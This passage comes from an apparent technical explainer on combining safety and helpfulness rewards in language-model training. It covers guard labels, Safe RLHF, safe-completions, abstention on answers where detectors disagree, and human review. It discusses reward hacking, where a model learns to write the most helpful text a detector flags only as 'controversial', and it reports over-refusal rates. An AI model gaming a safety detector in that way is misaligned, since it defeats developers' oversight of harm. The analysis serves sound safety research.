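- If the reasoning or the answer is unsafe, the reward is −10 or the helpfulness score, whichever is lower.
- If the answer is a refusal, the reward is −5 or the helpfulness score, whichever is lower.
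- Otherwise, the reward is the helpfulness score.

A refusal gets less reward than a safe, useful answer but generally more than an unsafe one, so training still favors refusing when the model can't produce a safe answer.

The team never defines "unsafe" in this formula. It may cover only answers labeled "unsafe", or it may also cover those labeled "controversial", as a similarly named test does elsewhere in the report. Suppose the four answers from the earlier example have helpfulness scores of 3, 4, −1 and 5, and the detector labels the disputed one "controversial". Each cell gives the reward, then the advantage.

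| Answer | Guard-only | Hybrid, "controversial" counts as unsafe | Hybrid, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain helpful answer | 1 / +1.00 | 3 / +1.60 | 3 / +0.86 |
| Disputed answer | 0 / −1.00 | −10 / −0.85 | 4 / +1.04 |
| Refusal | 1 / +1.00 | −5 / +0.09 | −5 / −0.52 |
| Harmful answer | 0 / −1.00 | −10 / −0.85 | −10 / −1.38 |

On one reading, training discourages the disputed answer as strongly as the harmful one. On the other, it reinforces the disputed answer most strongly, and the model would learn to write the most helpful text that the detector labels only as controversial. A developer who wants to copy this reward has to choose between the two readings.

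The experiment can't show which choice is better, because the hybrid reward differs from the guard-only one in its helpfulness score, its refusal penalty and possibly its treatment of "controversial" answers. Isolating the label's effect would have required keeping one reward fixed and changing only the score it gives controversial answers.

The safety results are also less certain for the hybrid model than for the guard-only model, because detectors disagree more when a model tries harder to help with dangerous prompts. Qwen3-235B and WildGuard both rated nearly all the guard-only model's answers safe, since refusals are easy to judge. For the hybrid model's answers in direct mode, Qwen3-235B rated 13.5% unsafe and WildGuard rated 1.9% unsafe.

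In one of the team's examples, a user asks how someone might arrange a grandmother's fall down the stairs to look accidental, supposedly for a thriller. Before training, the model described a rigged staircase and a cover-up. After hybrid training, it discussed the character's motives, false clues and guilt, but left out the method.

The low refusal rate doesn't prove that the model stopped over-refusing, because the team didn't report refusals of harmless prompts separately. If the 5.3% covers all 2,210 test prompts, the model refused about 117 of them, and anywhere from none to all of those could be among the 210 harmless ones. Arena-Hard, a test of general chat quality, provides some better evidence of usefulness. The model's win rate on it rose from 9.5% to 10.7% in direct mode and from 13.7% to 16.6% in thinking mode. But its accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell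 from 55.9% to 51.2% in thinking mode.

### Other ways to join safety and helpfulness

Developers combined the two goals in other ways before Qwen3Guard. None of those methods has a separate class for disputed answers, but each handles them in some way.

*Llama 2* (2023) describes a gate between two reward models that Meta trained, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The reward was the safety score if someone had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe answer, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it was the helpfulness score alone. On an untagged prompt, an answer with a safety score of 0.14 got a reward of 0.14 (before rescaling) however helpful it was, while one with a score of 0.16 lost nothing for being doubtful. With the threshold at 0.15, 89% of the answers that the gate caught in Meta's safety test were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of the unsafe ones. Qwen's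 hybrid reward is also a gate, but it uses labels instead of a threshold.

**A limit on average harm.** Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The cost is above zero for harmful answers, below zero for harmless ones and zero at the boundary. Training maximises helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit, which in practice means using

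reward = helpfulness − λ × cost

Here λ rises when the model's answers are too harmful on average and falls when they are safe enough. A disputed answer has a cost near zero, so it gets almost no penalty whatever the value of λ, while clearly safe answers get a bonus that grows with λ.

Dai and colleagues first wanted every answer to stay within the limit, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average harm score. This means safe answers can offset harmful ones. If the score is the log-odds of harm, an answer with a 1% chance of being harmful scores −4.6 and one with a 99% chance scores +4.6. A model could refuse half the time, give harmful answers the other half, and still average zero. The method includes an adjustable margin to tighten the limit.

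In "Safe RLHF", three rounds of training cut harmful answers from 53.1% to 2.5% on the paper's own test prompts. Adjusting λ, the weight on the cost, during training also worked better than any of the seven fixed weights tested. Harmlessness improved much less when the cost came from an ordinary safety classifier than when it came from the paper's cost model, which had also learned from people's judgements of which of two answers was more harmful. A detector trained only to separate safe from unsafe answers may be poor at telling bad answers from worse ones, and a reward has to make that distinction when every answer in a group is unsafe. The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, so the size of the difference may not carry over to other models.

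**Written rules.** Mu and colleagues broke OpenAI's guidelines into small yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of an answer, and the reward is

helpfulness score + w₁ × probability of statement 1 + w₂ × probability of statement 2 + …

Software chooses the weights so that, in example sets of four answers, a better answer's total is at least 1 higher than a worse one's. The rules depend on the kind of request. The best answer is to refuse some requests and comply with others, so any dispute over the kind of request is settled before the model writes an answer. Doubt about the answer still affects the total, because a statement with a probability of 0.5 contributes half its weight.

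After the team repaired the data behind the run that refused everything, human evaluators compared this method with training on human safety labels. The model trained on human labels gave no unsafe answers but refused 15.3% of harmless prompts. With the rules, 2.7% of answers were unsafe and the model refused 3.0% of harmless prompts. Larger graders also led to fewer needless refusals.

**A product.** OpenAI used a different reward for GPT-5, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe as

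reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety and helpfulness scores both run from 0 to 1. A severe violation gets a safety score of 0, which cancels any reward for helpfulness, and a borderline violation gets a safety score between 0 and 1. Offering a safe alternative counts as helpful, so a considerate refusal can receive a higher reward than a blunt one.

### Where the disputed answer lands

The next table compares these methods on one hypothetical case. The disputed answer has a safety score of 0.60, the mean of the three detectors' scores, and a helpfulness score of 0.9. A blunt refusal scores 0.99 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness. The table omits the written rules because their result depends on the kind of request.

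| Method | Disputed answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2*, untagged prompt | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| *Llama 2*, tagged prompt | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Dai and colleagues, λ = 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Dai and colleagues, λ = 1 | 1.31 | 4.70 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 0.54 | 0.10 |

With the gate, whether the disputed answer or the refusal wins depends on whether someone tagged the prompt. The limit on average harm makes the result depend on λ instead, and the refusal wins once λ exceeds about 0.19. Because λ changes with the model's responses to other prompts, the same disputed answer could beat a refusal at one point in training and lose to it at another. The product favours the disputed answer here, but only because the panel used the mean. Under the maximum-harm rule, the answer's safety score would be 0.10 and its product 0.09, slightly below the refusal's, and the answer would fail Meta's gate on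 any prompt.

The product is the only one of these methods with a published test on the requests where disputes are most likely. Yuan and colleagues call these requests dual-use because they seem legitimate but a detailed answer could do harm. One of their examples asks for the exact current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a firework material from 25 metres away. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which was trained on when to refuse, answered it in full but refused a blunter request for the same information. GPT-5 withheld the figures, pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft questions for a supplier.

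Those two models differ in many ways, so the team also trained a matched pair that differed only in safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the product-trained model was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the rest. The graders had to call every answer safe or unsafe, even the borderline ones, so the test can't show whether the improvement came from the intermediate safety scores or from rewarding partial help.

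### What later researchers kept

Several later methods build on the limit on harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Dai and colleagues' method gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will respect the limit, and replaces the limit with one that must hold with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the balance between reward and cost but applies it while the model is writing, without changing the model's weights.

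Under OpenAI's 2024 rules, the first step is to decide whether a request deserves a refusal, whereas the later GPT-5 reward is based on how much harm the answer itself would make easier. *RM-OPD* (2026) similarly focuses on the answer, using a language model to compare answers using written safety criteria. Under these criteria, "refusing is not automatically safer", and refusing a harmless request counts as a real failure. One judgement then covers both harm and over-refusal, but the judge also resolves any doubt about a disputed answer internally, so the developer can't set a separate reward for disputed answers.

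Later studies that train models with Qwen3Guard don't always keep its third class. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for AI agents, includes a comparison method that scores the detector's verdict as +1 or −1, so "controversial" must count as one or the other. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) has a middle category for prompts instead. On a "sensitive" prompt, a safe answer earns 0.5 and complying earns another 1.0, so most of the reward depends on not refusing.

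Mozilla.ai's software for screening text does keep the class. Its documentation, *qwen3 guard*, lists a risk score of 0.5 for "controversial", halfway between safe and unsafe. That is reasonable in a filter, but in group-relative training it has the same problem as the soft label described earlier. If the four answers in the earlier example earn 1, 0.5, 1 and 0, the disputed answer's advantage is −0.30. Without the harmful answer, it is −1.41, the same as it would be if "controversial" earned 0.

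## Leaving disputed answers out of the update

A separate class for disputed answers still needs a reward, and almost any reward pushes the model towards those answers or away from them. A developer who wants to do neither can leave them out of the update, which is called abstention. The model still writes these answers and the panel still scores them, but they don't directly affect the model's weights.

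### When declining to decide costs less

Some classifiers have a "reject option", which lets them decline to choose a class. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to C. K. Chow's work in 1957. Chow's rule is to decline when the expected cost of deciding is higher than the cost of declining. Suppose a false flag and a miss each cost 1 and declining costs c. For an answer with probability p of being harmful, the cheaper decision then costs p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. In the form given by *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the classifier should decline whenever

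c ≤ p ≤ 1 − c

When the penalty for declining is c = 0.3, the classifier declines if its estimated probability is between 0.3 and 0.7. Above c = 0.5 it never declines, because even a random guess has an expected loss of only 0.5.

The rule depends on how likely an answer is to be harmful, which isn't the same as how much the detectors disagree. In the earlier panel, where detectors A, B and C had known error rates and 10% of answers were harmful, only two combinations of flags are uncertain enough to drop at c = 0.3: B and C without A (42% likely to be harmful) and A and B without C (61%). Together they cover 3.9% of answers, but the detectors split on 33.3%, mostly because C raises many false flags. Dropping every split would needlessly discard about 29% of the data.

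*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) instead limits the share of cases that the classifier may decline in each class. A developer could set a similar limit so that a badly calibrated panel of classifiers can't drop half of the harmful answers from the update unnoticed.

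The penalty for abstaining is also hard to set. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) compares two settings of one language-model judge. The more cautious setting made wrong decisions 12.8 percentage points less often but abstained 14.7 points more often. By these estimates, it was better only if the penalty for abstaining was less than 87% of the penalty for a mistake. The evidence that it was better was firm only when that figure was below about 17%.

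If the developer leaves a disputed answer out of the update, the model learns nothing from it. Suppose a right update gains 1 and a wrong one loses w. An update that is right with probability q gains q − (1 − q)w on average, so abstaining is better when q is below w ÷ (1 + w). If w is 1, the developer should never abstain, because updating in the direction more likely to be right has a positive expected gain. If w is 3, the developer should abstain below 75% confidence. Abstaining therefore makes sense only if a wrong update does more harm than a right one does good.

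### Why a reward of zero is not abstention

In the four-answer example, the mean-harm rule gives the disputed answer a reward of 0.60, and the other three rewards average 0.68. The table shows each answer's advantage when the disputed answer's reward stays at 0.60, is set to 0, or is set to 0.68.

| Answer | Disputed answer gets 0.60 | Gets 0 | Gets 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain helpful answer | +0.79 | +0.93 | +0.73 |
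| Disputed answer | −0.17 | −1.12 | 0 |
| Refusal | +0.95 | +1.06 | +0.90 |
| Harmful answer | −1.56 | −0.87 | −1.63 |

A reward of 0 ranks the disputed answer last in the group, below the answer that all three detectors flag as harmful, and nearly halves the pressure against that harmful answer. A reward of 0.68, the group's mean, gives the disputed answer an advantage of zero.

A reward of 0 can even act as a bonus for a disputed answer. In the earlier example of Qwen's hybrid reward, the other three answers earned 3, −5 and −10, an average of −4, so a disputed answer with a reward of 0 would get an advantage of +0.61.

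A zero does amount to abstention if every answer in the group gets it, since equal rewards produce no advantages. *JURY-RL* (2026) considers this option for cases where a proof checker can't settle whether the most common answer in a group is right. Rewarding agreement with the majority would be risky, because if seven of eight answers agreed, the eighth would get an advantage of −2.65 whether or not it was right.

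The software could set the fourth advantage to zero directly, instead of substituting 0.68, and calculate the mean and standard deviation from the three kept answers. The kept advantages would then be smaller (+0.64, +0.78 and −1.41), because substituting the mean shrinks the standard deviation. With half of a group dropped, substitution makes the remaining advantages 41% larger. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a similar complication with a reward for declining to answer, which its designers added after normalisation to keep it out of the group's mean and standard deviation.

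An answer with zero advantage can still become more or less likely. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that the KL penalty still acts on it. The updates from the other answers also change the weights that produce it.

Developers already leave some answers out of the update for reasons other than disagreement, such as hitting the length limit before finishing. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with imperfect checkers, leaving these answers out helped when the limit was short but not when it was long.

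### Dropping disputed answers during training

Liu, Harrington and colleagues ran the most direct test of dropping answers on which judges disagree in *Judging the Judges* (October 2026). They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty. General-purpose language models rated each answer's quality against criteria written for that question. The judges weren't looking for harm, although some of the medical criteria concerned safe advice.

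For each answer, the software calculates how far apart the ratings are:

spread = (highest rating − lowest rating) ÷ (top of the scale − 1)

On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings of 4 and 2 have a spread of 0.5. If an answer's spread exceeds a threshold, the software replaces that answer's reward with the average reward of the answers it keeps, as with the 0.68 above. A threshold of 0.30 worked best on medical questions. At that setting, the software drops answers whose ratings are more than 1.2 points apart.

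The researchers also tried giving more weight to confident judges. A judge assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 5 before it writes one. The software uses these probabilities to calculate the average rating and its variance, then sets

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + variance)

Suppose one judge puts all its probability on a rating of 4 and the other splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4. The first has an average of 4 and a confidence of 1, and the second has an average of 3 and a confidence of 0.5. Weighting the averages by confidence gives a rating of 3.67, compared with 3.5 without weighting. The software divides the weighted rating by 5 to get the reward.

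The team tested the medical models on HealthBench, which grades answers to health questions against written criteria. The untrained model scored 0.257. Training with a single judge raised the score to 0.296 when the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 0.338 when it was DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.339 when it was GPT-4o mini. The next table shows the effect of dropping disputed answers.

| Source of the reward | No dropping | Dropping |
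|---|---|---|
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain mean | 0.307 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 | 0.364 |
| GPT-4o mini alone, with DeepSeek only helping to find disputes | 0.339 | 0.342 |

Averaging Gemini and DeepSeek did worse than using DeepSeek alone. Dropping the disputed answers, about 5% of the total, raised the result above either judge's alone. The last row best isolates the filter's effect, because the same judge supplies the reward in both columns, and the gain there is only 0.003. A plain mean of DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini still did poorly with the filter on, scoring 0.295.

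### How firm the gain is

GPT-4o mini had supplied some of the rewards and also graded these results, so the team had an unrelated model, GLM-5.3-Flash, grade the same answers. Confidence weighting combined with dropping disputed answers still scored highest, at 0.355. But the plain mean with dropping fell to 0.322, below the 0.332 for DeepSeek alone. The evidence for dropping by itself therefore depends on which model grades the answers.

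The results also changed erratically with the threshold. These are the scores for Gemini and DeepSeek on a sample of 1,000 HealthBench questions:

| Spread above which answers were dropped | Answers dropped | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No dropping | 0% | 0.314 |
| 0.35 | 2% | 0.273 |
| 0.30 | 5% | 0.330 |
| 0.25 | 9% | 0.301 |
| 0.15 | 14% | 0.251 |

Liu, Harrington and colleagues conclude that a cutoff of 0.15 removes too much of the training signal and a cutoff of 0.35 leaves in too many disputed answers. Leaving in too many could explain why dropping 2% of answers works less well than dropping 5%, but not why it works much less well than dropping none.

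Chance is a more likely explanation. This pair of judges gave whole-number ratings from 1 to 10, so the spread could only be a multiple of one ninth. Thresholds of 0.25 and 0.30 both lie between two ninths and three ninths, so by the published formula they drop the same answers, those whose ratings differ by at least three points. But the two runs scored 0.301 and 0.330. Unless the software departed from the formula, that gap of 0.029 is ordinary variation between training runs, and it is larger than the 0.016 gained by dropping disputed answers. The researchers repeated their training runs only for the science questions, so the published error margins for HealthBench don't include this variation.

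A threshold of 0.30 was also best for DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, which gives some support for using it. The team chose this threshold using half of the questions, and the score held up on the other half (0.362).

On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the best threshold dropped about 24% of answers. It raised the score from 0.372 to 0.412, compared with 0.406 for the best single judge. The difference between 0.412 and 0.406 was not statistically significant over five training runs.

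### What the filter threw away

In further runs that paired GPT-4o mini with a newer DeepSeek model, the filter dropped about a quarter of the 25,600 answers examined. GPT-4o mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of the dropped cases. It was the more lenient judge, so the disagreement was not mostly random noise. Calibrating both judges on the same labels might have removed much of the disagreement without discarding the answers.

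One dropped answer was about a child who refuses to donate bone marrow to her mother. The criteria required a clear statement that nobody should override the refusal, but the answer concluded that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o mini rated it 4.99 out of 5 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. DeepSeek's low rating was correct under the written criteria, but the filter discarded it along with the answer.

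Liu, Harrington and colleagues warn that their filter could also exclude cases where one judge correctly flags a safety problem that the others miss. This is a central problem for a panel of harm detectors, because a detector that covers a rare harm will often be the only one to flag it.

They also tried to make use of the dropped answers by scoring them again 10 to 50 steps later. With Gemini and DeepSeek, this gave 0.248 to 0.284, compared with 0.295 for the same kind of training without rescoring.

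### Applying the filter to harm detectors

With a threshold of 0.30, the filter would drop only the disputed answer from the four-answer example. That answer's harm scores run from 0.10 to 0.90, while the scores for each of the other answers are within 0.15 of each other. The same threshold wouldn't suit every panel, because the gap between the highest and lowest scores grows with the number of detectors. If each score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average gap is 0.11 for two detectors and 0.31 for ten. A panel of ten would drop about half its answers because of noise alone.

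Confidence weighting would barely change the harm scores, because a yes-or-no detector's variance is at most 0.25, which keeps its confidence between 0.8 and 1. The disputed answer's weighted harm score would be 0.404 instead of 0.400.

Dropping can also push the model towards refusal. Suppose the group has only the plain helpful answer, the disputed answer and the refusal. With the mean and no dropping, the helpful answer gets an advantage of +0.54, because the disputed answer lowers the group's average. Dropping the disputed answer leaves only the refusal for comparison. The helpful answer's reward is 0.93 and the refusal's is 0.99, and dividing by the standard deviation turns this small gap into advantages of −1.22 and +1.22. Training would then discourage a harmless, helpful answer on which all three detectors agree. Leaving out the division would reduce the advantages to about −0.03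 and +0.03, and a separate reward for helpfulness could reverse them.

Leaving out disputed answers may leave little to learn from on borderline requests. If three quarters of the answers to a prompt are disputed, 37% of eight-answer groups will have at most one undisputed answer, and such groups produce no advantages. The model then keeps handling these requests much as before, except for what it learns from other prompts. Yet disputed cases can be especially informative. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a team at Meta successfully trained a moderation classifier on only 61 examples, chosen because the model's own repeated verdicts on them conflicted.

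Dropping disputed answers doesn't remove shared errors, since the detectors agree on those answers. Afrin and Shihab add that this kind of filter can leave a worse mix of cases by removing difficult ones while keeping those that every judge gets confidently wrong. A possible example comes from HealthBench, where all seven trained models compared, including two trained with dropping, scored lower than the untrained model on 132 questions about medical emergencies.

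A large spread between detectors is also different from doubt within each one. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) treats the two separately when training on pairs of answers. It drops a pair if the reward models are individually unsure which answer is better, roughly when they put the probability for one answer between 0.29 and 0.71. This is much like Chow's rule with c = 0.29. When the models are confident but favour different answers, a stronger judge decides. Applied to harm scores, this approach would keep the disputed answer and send it to a stronger judge, because each detector is fairly sure of its own verdict. In tests on general quality, keeping the pairs that would have been dropped made little difference, and most of the benefit came from choosing which prompts went to the stronger judge.

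### Conflicts between safety and usefulness

*GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the nearest published test on safety, drops a different kind of disputed answer. It calculates one advantage for usefulness and another for harmlessness, and drops any answer for which one is positive and the other negative. It also weakens the update for prompts with many dropped answers. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method scored an average of 5.70 over three sets of prompts, compared with 5.60 for the same method without dropping and 5.43 for ordinary GRPO. Usefulness and harmlessness both improved. But the reward models that trained the model also graded it, so the test couldn't reveal reward hacking.

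The four-answer example shows a danger in this rule. With the earlier helpfulness scores of 3, 4, −1 and 5, the refusal is safe but unhelpful, the harmful answer is helpful but unsafe, and the disputed answer is helpful but slightly below average for safety. The rule drops all three and reinforces only the plain helpful answer. This removes the pull towards refusal, but also the penalty on the harmful answer, because that answer is helpful to the user.

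### Keeping the penalty when a specialist flags severe harm

A developer could drop mild disputes but still penalise an answer when a reliable specialist detector flags a severe harm. No published experiment has turned up that trains a model this way, so the following rule is a proposal:

1. If a specialist for a severe harm flags the answer, and tests on labelled answers show that its lone flags deserve a penalty, use 1 minus the specialist's harm score as the reward.
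2. Otherwise, if the spread is above the threshold, give the answer the average reward of the kept answers.
3. Otherwise, use the mean.

If C were such a specialist, the disputed answer would get a reward of 0.10 and an advantage of −1.02, but if C were an ordinary insult detector, it would get no update.

Whether a flag from the specialist alone deserves a penalty depends mostly on how often the specialist flags harmless answers. Suppose 1% of the answers to some chemistry prompts explain how to make a nerve agent, and the specialist flags 90% of those and 0.5% of the rest. If A and B don't cover this harm, an answer the specialist flags has a 65% chance of being harmful. If they do cover it but don't flag the answer, the chance falls to 11%, using the error rates given earlier. Both figures are far above the 1% threshold that applies when a miss is 100 times as bad as a false flag. But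 if the specialist flagged 20% of harmless answers, as C did in the earlier example, and A and B covered the harm, the chance would be only 0.3%, too low to justify a penalty.

Leaving a harmful answer out of the update does more damage than leaving out a harmless one, because the model can still produce it. Chow's rule with a fixed loss for declining doesn't account for this. Take an answer with an 11% chance of harm, where a false flag has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 100. If declining always has a loss of 0.3, the rule favours dropping any answer whose probability of harm is between 0.3% and 70%, including this one. But if dropping a harmful answer does at least a tenth as much damage as a miss, dropping this one has an average loss of at least 1.1, compared with 0.9 for penalising it. Abstention is therefore justified in fewer cases when the potential harm is more severe.

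Without the first step, dropping disputed answers would also leave harmful answers unpenalized when one classifier misses them. Training would remove the harmful answers that every classifier catches but not the disputed ones, so the disputed ones would make up a growing share of those that remain.

Some evidence from evaluation favours letting a minority of judges reject an answer. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) used 14 language models to check whether outputs were valid. The models accepted outputs too readily, and a majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid ones. When four votes were enough to reject an output, the largest error in assessing any of six systems was 2.8%, compared with 14.8% for a majority vote. However, four votes of 14 are stronger evidence than one detector's flag, and nobody was training a model to get past these judges.

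In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, a 2026 study, seven language models judged whether code was correct. They rejected correct code 33.7% of the time when the vote was close and 7.5% of the time otherwise. A specialist detector's false flags might also be concentrated among disputed answers, so a developer should measure its false-flag rate on those answers. An average over all harmless answers could make the flags that only this detector raises look much more reliable than they are.

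## Sending disputed answers to human reviewers

If a developer leaves a disputed answer out of the update, nobody finds out whether it was harmful. The developer can send it to a human reviewer instead, although human reviewers are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes too.

### What reviewers see and where their verdicts go

The training software picks the answers to send, for example those whose harm scores differ by more than 0.30. A reviewer reads the prompt, the answer and the content policy, then decides whether the answer breaks a rule and which one. The verdict can enter training at several points:

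- **The current update.** The software waits for the verdict and uses it as the reward.
- **The next round's data.** Training carries on without the disputed answers, and the developer adds the verdicts to the examples for a later round.
- **The detectors.** The developer retrains or recalibrates the panel on the verdicts, so one review can change the reward for many similar answers.

A verdict used as a reward needs to be on the same scale as the panel's scores. Otherwise, a verdict of "harmful" would give the disputed answer in the four-answer example a reward of 0, below the 0.12 that the clearly harmful answer gets from the detectors. If reviewers are right 90% of the time and the disputed answer was equally likely to be harmful or harmless before review, a reward of 0.10 is more accurate. The disputed answer then gets an advantage of −1.02, close to the clearly harmful answer's −0.98.

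Reviewers probably shouldn't see the panel's verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) had people fact-check sentences written by Google's Gemini, with varying help from an AI fact-checker. People who saw the checker's verdict and reasoning did worse than people without help on the sentences it got wrong. Showing only search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy without this side effect. But after the reviewers had more practice, the evidence stopped helping, and seeing the checker's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate overall. Evidence may also help less when reviewers assess harm, which often depends more on judgement than on facts they can look up.

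### The number of reviews

Suppose a training run has 1,000 steps and the model writes 4,000 answers in each. The filter that Liu, Harrington and colleagues tested dropped about 5% of answers to medical questions and 24% of answers to science questions. The table shows how much work it would take for people to review those shares of the run's answers instead of dropping them. It allows five minutes per review, the time that Gleave and Irving assume in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) for comparing two summaries.

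| Share disputed | Reviews per step | Reviews in the run | Full-time work for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 200,000 | 8 years |
| 24% | 960 | 960,000 | 38 years |

Hiring more reviewers shortens the wait but doesn't remove it. Fifty reviewers would take 20 minutes to check 200 answers. Waiting for them to finish at every step would add two weeks to the run, even if they worked around the clock.

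Training can continue while reviewers work, but the model changes before their verdicts arrive. A verdict on an answer the model no longer writes is of little use for updating the model, though it still helps calibrate the classifiers.

Labelling only a sample of answers for each pattern of flags, as described earlier, saves much more work. Three yes-or-no detectors can disagree in only six ways, so reviewing 300 answers for each pattern takes about 150 hours in total. That is enough to estimate each pattern's share of harmful answers to within about 6 percentage points. However, every answer with the same pattern then gets the same reward, whatever it contains.

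### Choosing the answers worth a review

A large disagreement doesn't necessarily make an answer worth reviewing. Research on "learning to defer" compares the panel with the reviewer and sends a case when

reviewer's expected error cost + cost of the review < panel's expected error cost

This differs from Chow's rule for abstention, where declining has a fixed cost, because a reviewer can be wrong too.

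This example uses the earlier panel with known error rates, where 10% of answers are harmful. It assumes that reviewers miss 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones, and that a false flag carries a loss of 1 and a review a loss of 0.1. Each cell below gives the loss from the panel's best decision, then the loss from a review.

| Detectors that flag the answer | Probability of harm | A miss costs 1 | A miss costs 100 |
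|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.00 / 0.20 | 0.10 / 0.21 |
| B only | 2% | 0.02 / 0.20 | 0.98 / 0.40 |
| C only | 3% | 0.03 / 0.20 | 0.97 / 0.54 |
| A only | 7% | 0.07 / 0.20 | 0.93 / 0.88 |
| B and C | 42% | 0.42 / 0.20 | 0.58 / 4.40 |
| A and B | 61% | 0.39 / 0.20 | 0.39 / 6.23 |
| A and C | 73% | 0.27 / 0.20 | 0.27 / 7.40 |
| All three | 98% | 0.02 / 0.20 | 0.02 / 9.93 |

If missing a harmful answer is as bad as penalizing a harmless one, only answers with exactly two flags are worth reviewing. They make up 6.9% of all answers, or 276 per step, compared with the 33.3% on which the detectors split. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrongful penalty, the answers with one flag, 26.4% of the total, are worth reviewing instead. Answers with two flags aren't, because the reviewer's verdict couldn't change the decision to penalize them. Even if a reviewer passed an answer that B and C had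 flagged, it would have about an 8% chance of being harmful, well above the 1% threshold for a penalty.

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, tested a rule of this kind on language models that moderate content. A small statistical model estimates whether each moderation verdict is right, based on the label probabilities, the language model's stated confidence, and whether it marked the case as inconclusive. The researchers set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of a mistake and assumed that reviewers are always right, so a review is worth its cost only if the verdict is more than about 64% likely to be wrong.

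In one test, GPT-4o mini gave about 900 verdicts, 150 of them wrong, and the method sent 148 to review. The published costs imply that about 100 of those 148 (68%) were wrong, so the reviews saved barely more than they cost. A simpler method, based on the gap between the two most likely labels, caught about as many mistakes but needed 331 reviews.

Bachar and colleagues report a much larger saving, with review cutting the cost from $127 to $38. But their formula counts the benefit of each caught mistake twice, because it leaves the mistake out of the total and then also subtracts its cost. Counting the benefit once gives a cost of about $120, or about $220 with the simpler method of choosing cases. Choosing cases well still matters a great deal, since the simpler method cost more than having no reviewers.

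Any such rule depends on how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Hu measured the error rate on the texts that remain after people review the half on which a model is least confident. Gemma 2's error rate was 8.4% on the remaining texts, compared with 17.3% on all of them. OLMo 2's was still 25%, compared with 32%. Temperature scaling can't help here because it doesn't change the order of a single model's confidence scores. In a panel, though, calibrating each detector can change which answers count as disputed.

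Reviewers can improve the result even if they are less accurate than the AI overall. On the 1,918 sentences in Jain and colleagues' test, the AI checker was right 87.7% of the time and a majority vote of people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the checker only 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing people the quoted evidence raised it to 91.3%. The researchers chose the confidence threshold after seeing the results, but combining people's verdicts with the checker's also beat the checker alone at a range of other thresholds.

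### Labelling where the panel disagrees

Reviews can also improve the detectors. Query by committee, a method for choosing which examples to label, trains several models and has people label the cases on which the models disagree most. Those labels should improve the models more than labels on cases they already handle well.

Gleave and Irving tested this with reward models that predict which of two summaries people prefer. They repeatedly drew 16 pairs of summaries at random and selected one pair to label, until they had 4,096 labels. Selecting the pair the models disagreed on most did not significantly beat selecting at random. Neither did selecting the pair the models were least sure about overall.

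The researchers offer two explanations. People are often split over which summary is better, so a label on such a pair is close to random. The reward models were also too alike, because the researchers had fine-tuned them all from the same language model. In a separate test, where a larger set of labels defined the right answers, the correlation between the models' disagreement and their error was at most 0.36. A panel of harm detectors from different developers may do better because its members have less in common, but the first problem remains if people are also split over the disputed answers.

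*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) describes how OpenAI used active learning to choose training examples for its moderation detector. About 40% of the chosen texts had at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4% of randomly selected texts. After three rounds of about 2,000 texts each, the detector had improved more in every category than one trained on random texts. Active learning includes methods other than query by committee, so the result doesn't show that disagreement is the best way to choose examples.

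The two studies probably differ in large part because hateful texts are rare. Only 0.17% of random texts were hateful, so a random batch of 2,000 would contain three or four, while a chosen batch would contain about 60. By contrast, every pair of summaries provides information about which summary is better. Harm detection is closer to the OpenAI case, at least once training has made harmful answers rare.

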